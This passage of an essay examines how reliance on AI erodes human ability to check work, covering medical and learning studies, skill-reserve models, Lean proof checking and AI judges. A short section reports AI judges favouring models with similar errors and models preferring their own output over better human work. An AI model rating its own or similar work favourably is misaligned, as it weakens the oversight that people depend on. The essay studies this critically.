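This trial can't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the less experienced ones, nearly a year and a half passed between the first and last phases. They might have been expected to improve in that time anyway, so the figures could look the same even if AI held them back.

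Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre with an arrangement closer to the Polish one, where half of the examination rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023. Among 4,712 matched patients, the detection rate in procedures without AI didn't decline over the three years. This makes it less likely that working with AI on some days is enough to harm doctors' performance on the others, although doctors at this one centre may have been improving for other reasons.

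The colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about experienced doctors, but no firm estimate of the harm. They provide even less evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that the tools could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until somebody took the tools away.

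### Learning with AI at hand

Experiments on learning are closer to the trainees' situation. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose which of them could use AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower and hadn't finished the task significantly faster. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below roughly three quarters of those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming most like checking somebody else's work.

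The developers who handed the work over to the AI scored lowest, while those who used it to understand the library did better. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

A larger experiment did control how the AI helped. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than others on the practice problems and 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A separate group used a version that offered hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that those students did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss in exam scores. Both groups used the same underlying model.

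People can do worse without AI after using it only briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked through fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant and could type "answer?" to get a solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used it did worse and gave up more easily. They had probably missed some practice on the earlier problems, or didn't feel like doing by hand what the assistant had just been doing for them. They are unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in one session. Some of the fall in Poland might have a similar explanation.

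AI can also improve what people can do without it. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had access to an assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, which is a large gain. But the AI did the assessing, so people trained this way might become good at the task without becoming good at assessing it.

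Most of these experiments measured whether people could do a task themselves, rather than whether they could judge someone else's work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises some that are closer to the verifier problem. In one, people checked claims with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate while they had the AI's help, but their accuracy before each session didn't improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using it fell from week to week. In another study, Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they used it, but detected no loss or improvement afterwards.

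How automated help affects people's ability to check work seems to depend mainly on whether they still do the thinking themselves. Fan considers this likely but not established, because no experiment has directly controlled how much of the thinking people did. Fan also argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is making people in general more or less capable. The experiments that measure unaided ability are small, and the companies with data on millions of users see only the work people do with AI.

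### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

An organisation might let its staff's skill decline on purpose. Gan and Gan model one that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much to spend on keeping the reviewers in practice. Their model uses the square of d′, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

The 0.25 measures how well people can tell good work from bad without training for the task. A weak checker adds 2.25 and a strong one adds 16. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the good work, they catch a share of the errors equal to Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

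Suppose the reviewers' skill is 0.48 and the organisation could train them to reach 1.48. With the weak checker, the training would raise the share of errors caught from about 53% to 64%. With the strong checker, it would raise the share only from 99.3% to 99.5%, so an organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for the training.

Gan and Gan simulated how organisations would behave after the checker had worked without interruption for a long time, and what would happen if it then failed. The figures below come from that simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

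| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker catches almost all bad work until the checker fails. Its reviewers then do little better than people untrained for the task, who would catch 12.6% of it. The reviewers start retraining at once and have nearly caught up ten periods later, but a lot of bad work may have got through by then.

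In the model, managers know that skill fades, and the organisation pays for all the harm its mistakes cause. Over a long run that includes checker failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so buying the strong checker is sensible. But during the failures alone, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. An organisation that pays for only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that pays for 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that pays for all of it.

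The result depends on the checker substituting for human skill. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and better versions of those tools might make expertise more valuable. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If the failure goes unnoticed, nobody starts retraining, and the reviewers may go on trusting the checker.

There is some evidence that real organisations lose skill this way without planning to. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had become less skilled over several years of relying on software. They concluded that workers and managers can both fail to notice such a loss.

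### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organisation could promise to retrain people whenever its checker fails. Gan and Gan show why that isn't enough. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to do the job safely, people lose 10% of their skill in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, its skill over those four periods will be:

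1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729

It is therefore below what it needs for three of the four periods. To have 1 left in the last of them, it must start with:

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

So it needs about 37% more skill than the job requires. If training took eight periods, it would need 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the skill the job requires.

In the model, an organisation that must always catch at least half of all errors would need reviewers who catch about 60% of them on the day the checker fails. If they caught only 50% that day, they would catch about 41% by the fourth period.

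The 10% loss and the four-period delay are made-up numbers, but Gan and Gan propose tests that an organisation could use to estimate its own. An organisation could manage with a smaller reserve if some trainees were about to qualify, if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice, or if it could stop work until the checker was running again, which a software company can do by postponing an update but an airline can't do mid-flight.

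### When every firm cuts its trainees

Organisations that let their own reviewers' skill decline may expect to hire experts from elsewhere, which works as long as someone else is training them. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares the experts in a profession to a shared pasture. A firm that cuts its junior jobs keeps all the savings, but every firm in the profession bears the cost of having fewer experts later.

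Suppose an accounting firm spends $60,000 on training a junior, who then becomes worth an extra $100,000 to whichever firm employs them. The junior has a 40% chance of staying, so the training is worth $40,000 to the firm. If the junior also does $30,000 worth of routine work during the training, the net cost is only $30,000, and the firm will go ahead. Now suppose AI can do the routine work for almost nothing. The training then costs the firm nearly the full $60,000, so the firm stops offering it, even though a trained accountant would still be worth $100,000 to the profession.

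Lovett argues that most professions got their experts because firms needed somebody to do the junior work, not out of duty to the profession, and the juniors learned from doing it. The experienced people firms hire today started 5 to 20 years ago, so if firms stopped training juniors in 2023, Lovett would expect a shortage of experienced people to appear between about 2030 and 2045.

The main evidence that firms are cutting junior jobs comes from American payroll records. Lovett reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) examined records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, even after the researchers controlled for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In less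 exposed occupations, employment of young and older workers grew at similar rates.

This fits Lovett's argument, but it covers only three years and a few occupations. Firms that expect a downturn may also cut junior jobs first, whether or not they use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI. Job counts also don't measure what the remaining juniors are learning. Some may keep their jobs but let AI do the difficult parts, in which case employment would look healthy while fewer people learned to check the work. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, likewise argue that when AI replaces work that people used to learn from, novices lose the most and the effects take time to appear.

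Lovett calls this a prediction. He says no one has yet seen a profession run out of expertise in this way, and that most professions are still healthy. The prediction applies only where AI takes over the work that juniors learn from and they can't easily learn the same things at school. He thinks nursing and the building trades are less at risk, because people learn them largely through physical work. If AI became reliable enough to need no human checking, the problem would be lost jobs rather than lost expertise.

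A profession could also decide to protect its training. Lovett cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that many communities had kept shared pastures, forests and fisheries going for generations by agreeing on rules and punishing people who broke them. Medicine already requires trainees to practise under supervision, but software companies can hire as few beginners as they like.

### Rules that require practice

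In some dangerous jobs, the law already requires people to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Because an ordinary shift gives little practice with emergencies, operators also rehearse certain abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test.

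These rules address much, but not all, of what worried Bainbridge. Operators can use a simulator to practise handling only the faults that somebody has thought of, so she recommended teaching them general strategies for solving problems.

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement while the autopilot flies most of every trip. The requirement does little to preserve the skills that Casner's pilots had the most trouble with.

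In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration noticed that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on normal flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for making sure that pilots who used automation could still fly well without it, and that it was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

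## Whether machines can take over the judging

Making people practise judging work is worth the effort only if somebody will still need human judges. Few shopkeepers can still do long division quickly, but this hardly matters because they have calculators. If a machine could judge bridge designs as reliably as a calculator divides, engineers could give up that skill too, and would only have to make sure the machine kept working.

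People sometimes have to catch a computer's arithmetic mistakes. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely was doing long calculations with prime numbers when he noticed that some results were slightly off. He traced the errors to a fault in how Intel's new Pentium chip divided numbers. He found it because he could compare the results with those from a machine with an older chip, which didn't have the fault, and because he cared about digits that most users would never have looked at.

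Two kinds of machine now judge intellectual work. A proof checker tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. An AI judge is an AI model that grades or compares pieces of work, much as a human examiner would.

### What a proof checker checks

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can pack equal spheres more tightly than grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and then said they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales wanted more certainty, so from 2003 to 2014 he led a project that rewrote the proof in a language a computer could check.

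Many mathematicians now use a proof checker called Lean, which works roughly like this:

1. Somebody writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof as computer code.
3. A large program translates the code into very small logical steps.
4. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against a few fixed rules, and accepts the proof only if every step passes.

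The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so people have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. Yu and Jia's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) recounts that in the early 2010s, a bug in the kernel of another proof checker, Coq, briefly let false theorems through. Programmers have since written several versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so they can be used to check each other, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

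The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this could write a statement about differences and get a valid proof of something they didn't intend.

A proof can also come with code that verifies a different argument. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in a paper with accompanying Lean code. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Mathematicians have also argued about whether the formal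 result answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. The kernel couldn't help with either problem, and people who understood fluid equations had to raise them.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that, apart from some easily found exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function's behaviour determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

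The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement, in which they answer four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently proposed for any such proof.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had written it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for 1 is needed because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib supplies one by convention and the statement excludes that point. A number theorist can see that this is harmless,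 but most other people would have to take it on trust.

The second question is whether the code runs without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all produced the same file. The third is whether the code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed that it does. The last is whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted it, including two with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

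On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff published a version of about 76,000 lines, also written by Claude, and a more readable one of about 300,000. A powerful computer took 21 hours to process the original, but an ordinary one can process the short version in an hour or two, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran the short version through several checkers and found no errors.

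Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Only one of the original's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that, soon after the announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the proof was almost certainly correct but no human understood it yet. Rubinstein has since explained the main argument in 15 steps, and other people have published reconstructions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that AI did much of the work on these accounts and that no independent person has fully reviewed them.

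The proof is a good example of a machine taking over most of a difficult judgement. Someone still had to read one line and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. If every number theorist retired tomorrow, the kernel would still accept good proofs and reject bad ones, but people would gradually lose the ability to tell what the accepted proofs had established, starting with new statements that no number theorist had vetted.

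### Ten thousand pages

The classification of finite simple groups is almost the reverse case, because some people understand its proof but no machine has checked all of it. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in pieces, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, and Yu and Jia put the printed proof at around ten thousand journal pages.

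Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But one large part relied on a manuscript about "quasithin" groups that Geoffrey Mason never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith replaced it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, and in 2004 Aschbacher announced that, as far as he knew, this filled the last gap. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a small case that the original proof had also missed.

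For about twenty years, then, mathematicians cited a theorem whose proof was missing a part longer than most textbooks. Some specialists knew about the gap, but people in other fields were unlikely to find it themselves. Like the Italians' fundamental theorem, the classification was true, so later work didn't expose the gap. A proof checker would not have certified the theorem until somebody filled it.

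In 2015, *Scientific American* described a race to write the proof down properly before the few ageing experts who understood it were gone. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had started a second-generation proof, meant to be shorter and collected in one place. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023. In November 2024, *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu 2024) described the last volumes as close to completion, at about 5,000 pages in total.

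Computers have checked parts of the classification. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of one early result, the odd order theorem, after six years. In the discussion that Wu started, Buzzard said the rest was too long for people to formalise, but that AI might soon manage it. Another mathematician, Johan Commelin, wanted people to write the formal statement even if AI did the proofs.

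AI has since become much better at this. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. At the same number of lines per page, the second-generation proof would take about 10 million lines, so its length is no longer a reason to think formalizing it is impossible. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, keeps a chronicle of Lean projects. Its entries up to September 2026 include Fermat's theorem but not the classification.

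A formal proof would settle whether the classification has any more gaps, but it wouldn't replace the people who know why the argument proceeds as it does or which parts might help with a different problem.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Many mathematicians think this kind of understanding is the main purpose of a proof. In *Knowledge Collapse*, a Boston Review essay, Michael Harris accepts that proof checkers can guarantee that an argument is valid, but says that on their own they don't make anyone wiser. He borrows the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to find such reasons. Computers had already tested the hypothesis so thoroughly that Harris considers it as good as proved for any commercial purpose.

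Harris also expects AI to flood journals with plausible papers that referees can't cope with. Journals could require a formal version of every paper, but then somebody would have to check that it matched the readable one. Hansen's team found such a mismatch a few months after the essay came out.

In September 2026, about two dozen leading mathematicians argued in an open letter that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, and that without such people the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians would be lost (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). Terence Tao, who signed the letter, said in a lecture the next month that pursuing problem-solving alone was now harming the long-term health of mathematics (according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

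Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* argues that such fears are old and have typically been wrong. Mathematicians got calculators and went on doing mathematics, only faster. That is a fair point about calculators, because someone who gives up long division still knows what division is for. It is less clear that people who stopped following proofs would still know which theorems were worth proving, or notice an error in a formal statement, and it is too early to tell.

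Proof checkers can also help people understand proofs. In 2020, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a computer check of one of his theorems because he had small doubts about the proof. Commelin led a team that checked it and found only minor things to correct. Lean FRO (2026) says that the team verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it, using the proof checker Lean as a guide. Scholze compared his proof to a thick jungle and Lean to an assistant for finding a way through. Proof checkers could also help people understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which shrank by more than 99% in five days.

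### AI judges and the experts they copy

Most work has no formal version for a kernel to check. In *LLM verification*, the economist Cunningham (2025) predicts that AI models will judge it anyway. A blog post or legal memo might come with a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT each found the facts accurate, the logic consistent and the main idea new.

Cunningham thinks machine judging could make credentials less important. Suppose readers can't separate a paper's quality from its polish. Their overall impression was still a decent guide to quality when good authors also wrote the most polished papers. AI helps everyone write polished papers, so readers will rely more on the author's reputation, which is bad for beginners. But if AI also makes quality easy to check, readers will need reputation less. Cunningham suggests that models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing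 them, which would favour unknown people with good work.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on answers that AI models had given to questions about the news. The researchers first interviewed experts in fields such as journalism and intelligence analysis, and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Two other experts used the standards to label examples, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The researchers then adjusted an AI judge to match the experts' labels as closely as they could, and tested it on examples they had held back.

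The two experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the final labels on F1, a different measure that combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The experts agreed less about which way a biased answer leaned, scoring 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The AI judge's F1 on that question was 0.79.

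For comparison, the researchers asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways of rating the sources an answer cited. The agents saw examples but not the experts' standards or labels. The calibrated judge also used Claude Code.

| Compared with the experts | Calibrated judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (1 = same order) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
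| Identifying bad sources (0 = chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers by their sources | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't replace expert reasoning, but their comparison doesn't quite show that. The experts had decided that "bad" sources included commercial, informal and state-controlled ones, and the uncalibrated agents had to guess this. A good journalist who had never seen the marking scheme might also have disagreed with the panel. A more informative test would have given an uncalibrated agent the written standards and measured how much of the gap remained. Goldfarb and colleagues work for Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind, so they have an interest in the result.

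Even the calibrated judge's rankings of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely. Every figure in the table measures agreement with one panel. The researchers acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as the truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

This kind of judge preserves some of the expertise of the people it copies, much as graded tea samples let a beginner learn without a teacher. But it can't replace those people for long. Goldfarb and colleagues say that each new field needs its own experts and standards. If the experts disappeared, their successors could still test the judge on the old labelled cases, but they would have no way to label new ones, such as a kind of propaganda that didn't exist when the panel met.

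### Three ticks from three models

Cunningham's checklist has a column for each of several models, presumably because one model might catch what another misses. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

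Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which only 10 are sound. Three AI judges each approve all the sound papers and mistakenly approve 10% of the unsound ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve about one unsound paper:

990 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1

A paper with three ticks would then have a 91% chance of being sound. But if half of each judge's mistakes were on papers that fool all three, about 50 unsound papers would get three ticks, and such a paper would have only about a 17% chance of being sound. The journal's editors would see all three judges agree in either case.

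As AI makes papers easier to write, a larger share of a journal's submissions may be unsound. A proof checker remains reliable in this situation, since it accepts almost no false proofs however many it receives. But an AI judge that was good enough when most submissions were sound might be nearly useless when most are unsound.

Models may also overrate work that resembles their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models it had tried on its own research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff knew their field well enough to recognise the better work, but a customer who used the model because they lacked that knowledge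 would have seen only a favourable review.

### Who would notice a wrong verdict

In mathematics, a second proof checker could expose a faulty kernel within hours. Noticing a faulty formal statement takes a person who knows the subject. Famous problems usually have plenty of such people, but a misleading statement in a proof that few people care about could go unnoticed for years, until somebody tried to use the result.

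Judgments of software are less reliable than this, because people usually test a program without proving anything about it. Cunningham considers it easy to find out whether code passes a particular test, but hard to find out whether it does what its users need. If an AI judge approves a banking program that miscalculates balances, customers will complain, but a security hole in the same program may go unnoticed until a thief finds it.

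Lawyers have opponents who are paid to find mistakes. If an AI judge approves a memo that cites an imaginary case, the other side can look the case up and embarrass whoever relied on it. Tax offices similarly look for mistakes in tax returns. This protection would weaken if both sides checked the work with the same model, or with models that miss the same mistakes.

Medicine has no opponent of this kind. If an AI tool misses a growth in a patient's bowel and the doctor has come to rely on the tool, the first sign of the mistake may be a cancer years later. Someone would then have to review the old video and recognise what the tool had missed. A hospital could have doctors review videos regularly, but they would still need to be able to find growths without the tool.

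A wrong verdict about whether a news report is neutral would be hardest to notice, because no later event will settle the question. Readers will complain whether the judge is biased or fair. Disagreement between several AI judges might signal a problem, but it would not reveal a bias they all share. The best check would be a new panel of people who had learned to judge the news for themselves.

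## Whether anyone would notice: the signs of a lost standard

A new panel can check an old one only if someone still knows how to tell good work from bad. Samo Burja argues that a society without such people wouldn't know anything needed checking.

### Burja's argument

In Palladium, Burja imagines an Institute of Pottery that can no longer train anyone to make good pots. He thinks it would keep quiet about this, because institutions hardly ever abolish themselves. Science or philosophy could be in the same state today, he says, and we wouldn't know. The people who would have noticed are gone, and their successors copy the outward forms of the work without realising that they have lost the substance. His argument goes roughly like this:

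1. Only people who have a skill can recognise that others have lost it.
2. Once a society has lost the skill, it has no such people.
3. The institutions that were supposed to pass the skill on won't announce that they have failed.
4. So nobody notices.

Burja also thinks decline is often too slow to see. He describes the fall of the Roman Empire as an economy shrinking by about 1% a year for two hundred years. At that rate, about 13% of the economy would be left at the end. Someone who lived through forty of those years would have lost a third of it, but only about 1% in any one year.

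Pottery is an awkward example for him, because people who can't make a pot can still see when one leaks. The same is true of a laser or a loaf of bread that fails. The first step of the argument is much more plausible for work that fails slowly or out of sight, such as a diagnosis or a pension plan.

Old work can also reveal a loss. Burja mentions that people who wandered among ruined Roman aqueducts decided that giants had built them, and that the Greeks credited the walls of Mycenae to the Cyclopes. He takes this as evidence of how badly people understand past achievements. But the wanderers were wrong only about who had built the aqueducts, and they had noticed that nobody they knew could build one. An old legal opinion is less helpful, since someone who can't judge legal opinions won't be impressed by it.

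The second step assumes that nobody is left to ask, but usually somebody abroad can still judge the work, as when foreign mathematicians stopped trusting the Italian geometers. This protection weakens as more countries train their experts from the same textbooks. Later generations may also relearn the skill and reassess the earlier work, but too late to help the people who relied on bad judges in the meantime.

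Burja is probably right that institutions hide their failures, but their auditors and rivals often don't. Government auditors, for example, told the public about Fogbank. Individuals speak up too. In the 70s AD, Pliny the Elder concluded from a colossal bronze statue of the emperor Nero that the knowledge of how to cast bronze had died out, even though he thought its sculptor was as good as any in the past and Nero had been ready to supply gold and silver. Burja himself makes an exception for the thinkers of Zhou China, who wrote about their society's collapse while living through it.

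Such warnings are hard to interpret because they are so common. Pliny wrote when the empire was near its height, and people have complained about falling standards in good times and bad ever since. When a skill really is disappearing, somebody will probably say so, but everyone else may dismiss it as the usual complaint.

### What would count against the argument

Burja calls a related idea, that the Industrial Revolution may have stopped in the West, "strikingly hard to defeat". Pollution there has fallen, which people usually attribute to cleaner technology. Palladium raises the possibility that American firms moved their factories to China partly because their managers and workers had forgotten how to run assembly lines.

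If complaints about decline count as evidence of decline, and a lack of complaints is taken to mean that nobody is left to complain, then neither can count against the claim that standards have declined. The claim would be hard to refute even if it were false.

Suppose nobody gives a serious warning of lost skill in 90% of the fields that have lost it and 95% of the fields that haven't. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a field has lost its skill should lower this to about 19% after learning that nobody has given such a warning. Silence is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and it would suggest decline only if warnings were more common in healthy fields than in declining ones.

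The idea that American firms have lost the ability to run assembly lines can be tested. If it were true, well-funded attempts to bring production back would keep failing until somebody relearned the work. If firms had left only because wages were lower in China, new factories would cost more to run but would make good products fairly soon.

If judges can still catch faults that somebody has hidden in the work they review, or predict which of several new bridges will need repairs first, that is evidence against a loss. A field that does well on such tests could still have lost some skill that nobody tested, but that is a much smaller claim. Burja's argument is a good reason to start testing fields that nobody tests, but not a reason to believe that they have already lost anything.

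### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a forged decree in which Constantine, Rome's first Christian emperor, thanks Pope Sylvester for baptising him and curing his leprosy. He gives the pope a palace, a crown and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces, and says he will move east and build a new capital. Medieval popes could use it to argue that they ranked above kings.

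Christopher Coleman, who translated *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922), argues from the wording that somebody in the papal offices forged the Donation, probably under Pope Paul I (757–767). Fried (2007), in *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini*, blames Frankish churchmen of the ninth century. By about 850 the Donation was part of a large, widely copied collection of forged church documents. Pope Leo IX drew on it in the 1050s in a dispute with Constantinople, and Coleman counts at least ten popes who cited it.

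Many people who argued about the decree had never read it. Fried notes that only about a third of the twelfth- and thirteenth-century copies of the standard collection of church law included it, and a commentator wrote in about 1215 that the schools didn't teach it. The decree gives the pope estates on "various islands", but by 1091 Pope Urban II was claiming all islands, apparently without objection.

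Some people did doubt the Donation. In 1001, the emperor Otto III rejected it as a forgery. In the 1140s, the historian Otto of Freising found that the story didn't fit older histories. According to a source he trusted, Constantine was baptised late in life, in Nicomedia rather than Rome. He also reported an argument from the emperor's supporters, who pointed out that Constantine had left the West to one of his sons, which would have been odd if he had already given it to the pope. He left the question open because he didn't think his book was the place to settle it. A thirteenth-century reader wrote in the margin that Otto was wrong about the baptism, since the papal court held the opposite view and was to be preferred.

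A few years after Otto's chronicle, an opponent of the pope named Wezel told the emperor Frederick Barbarossa that even labourers and women in Rome could prove to the most learned men that the Donation was a lie. He was probably exaggerating, but scholars were not the only people who suspected it.

### How Valla exposed it

Lorenzo Valla wrote his attack on the decree in 1440, while he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon. Alfonso was fighting Pope Eugenius IV over land in Italy, so Valla was not neutral.

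Valla's simplest argument is that the decree contradicts itself about Constantinople. It places the pope above the bishop of that city, but near the end Constantine announces that he is going to build it. He supposedly issued the decree a few days after he became a Christian, when the city didn't exist yet.

Much of the essay is about language:

- The decree uses *seu*, which means "or" in classical Latin, where it needs a word for "and".
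- It has Constantine make churchmen "patricians", a title that Valla had found only in books about later times.
- For "we decree that they should use", it has *decernimus quod uti debeant*. A classical writer would have put *decernimus ut utantur*, and Valla says that the longer form is how uneducated people of his own day talked.
- It mentions banners called *banna*. Valla couldn't find out what the word meant.

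Valla also noticed that the decree describes how Constantine laid the finished document on St Peter's body. Constantine could hardly have written about this before he did it. As a boy, Valla had been told that Job wrote the Book of Job, and had asked how Job could have described his own death.

Some of Valla's objections were wrong. He insisted that a diadem was a plain band of cloth, but Constantine's later coins show him in one set with jewels. He asked who had ever heard of anyone being made a patrician, but Constantine did give people that title, though only in the 330s, well after the supposed date of the decree. Valla loved the Latin of Cicero's time and tended to treat anything else as ignorance, so he counted some changes in custom as mistakes. His case didn't depend on them.

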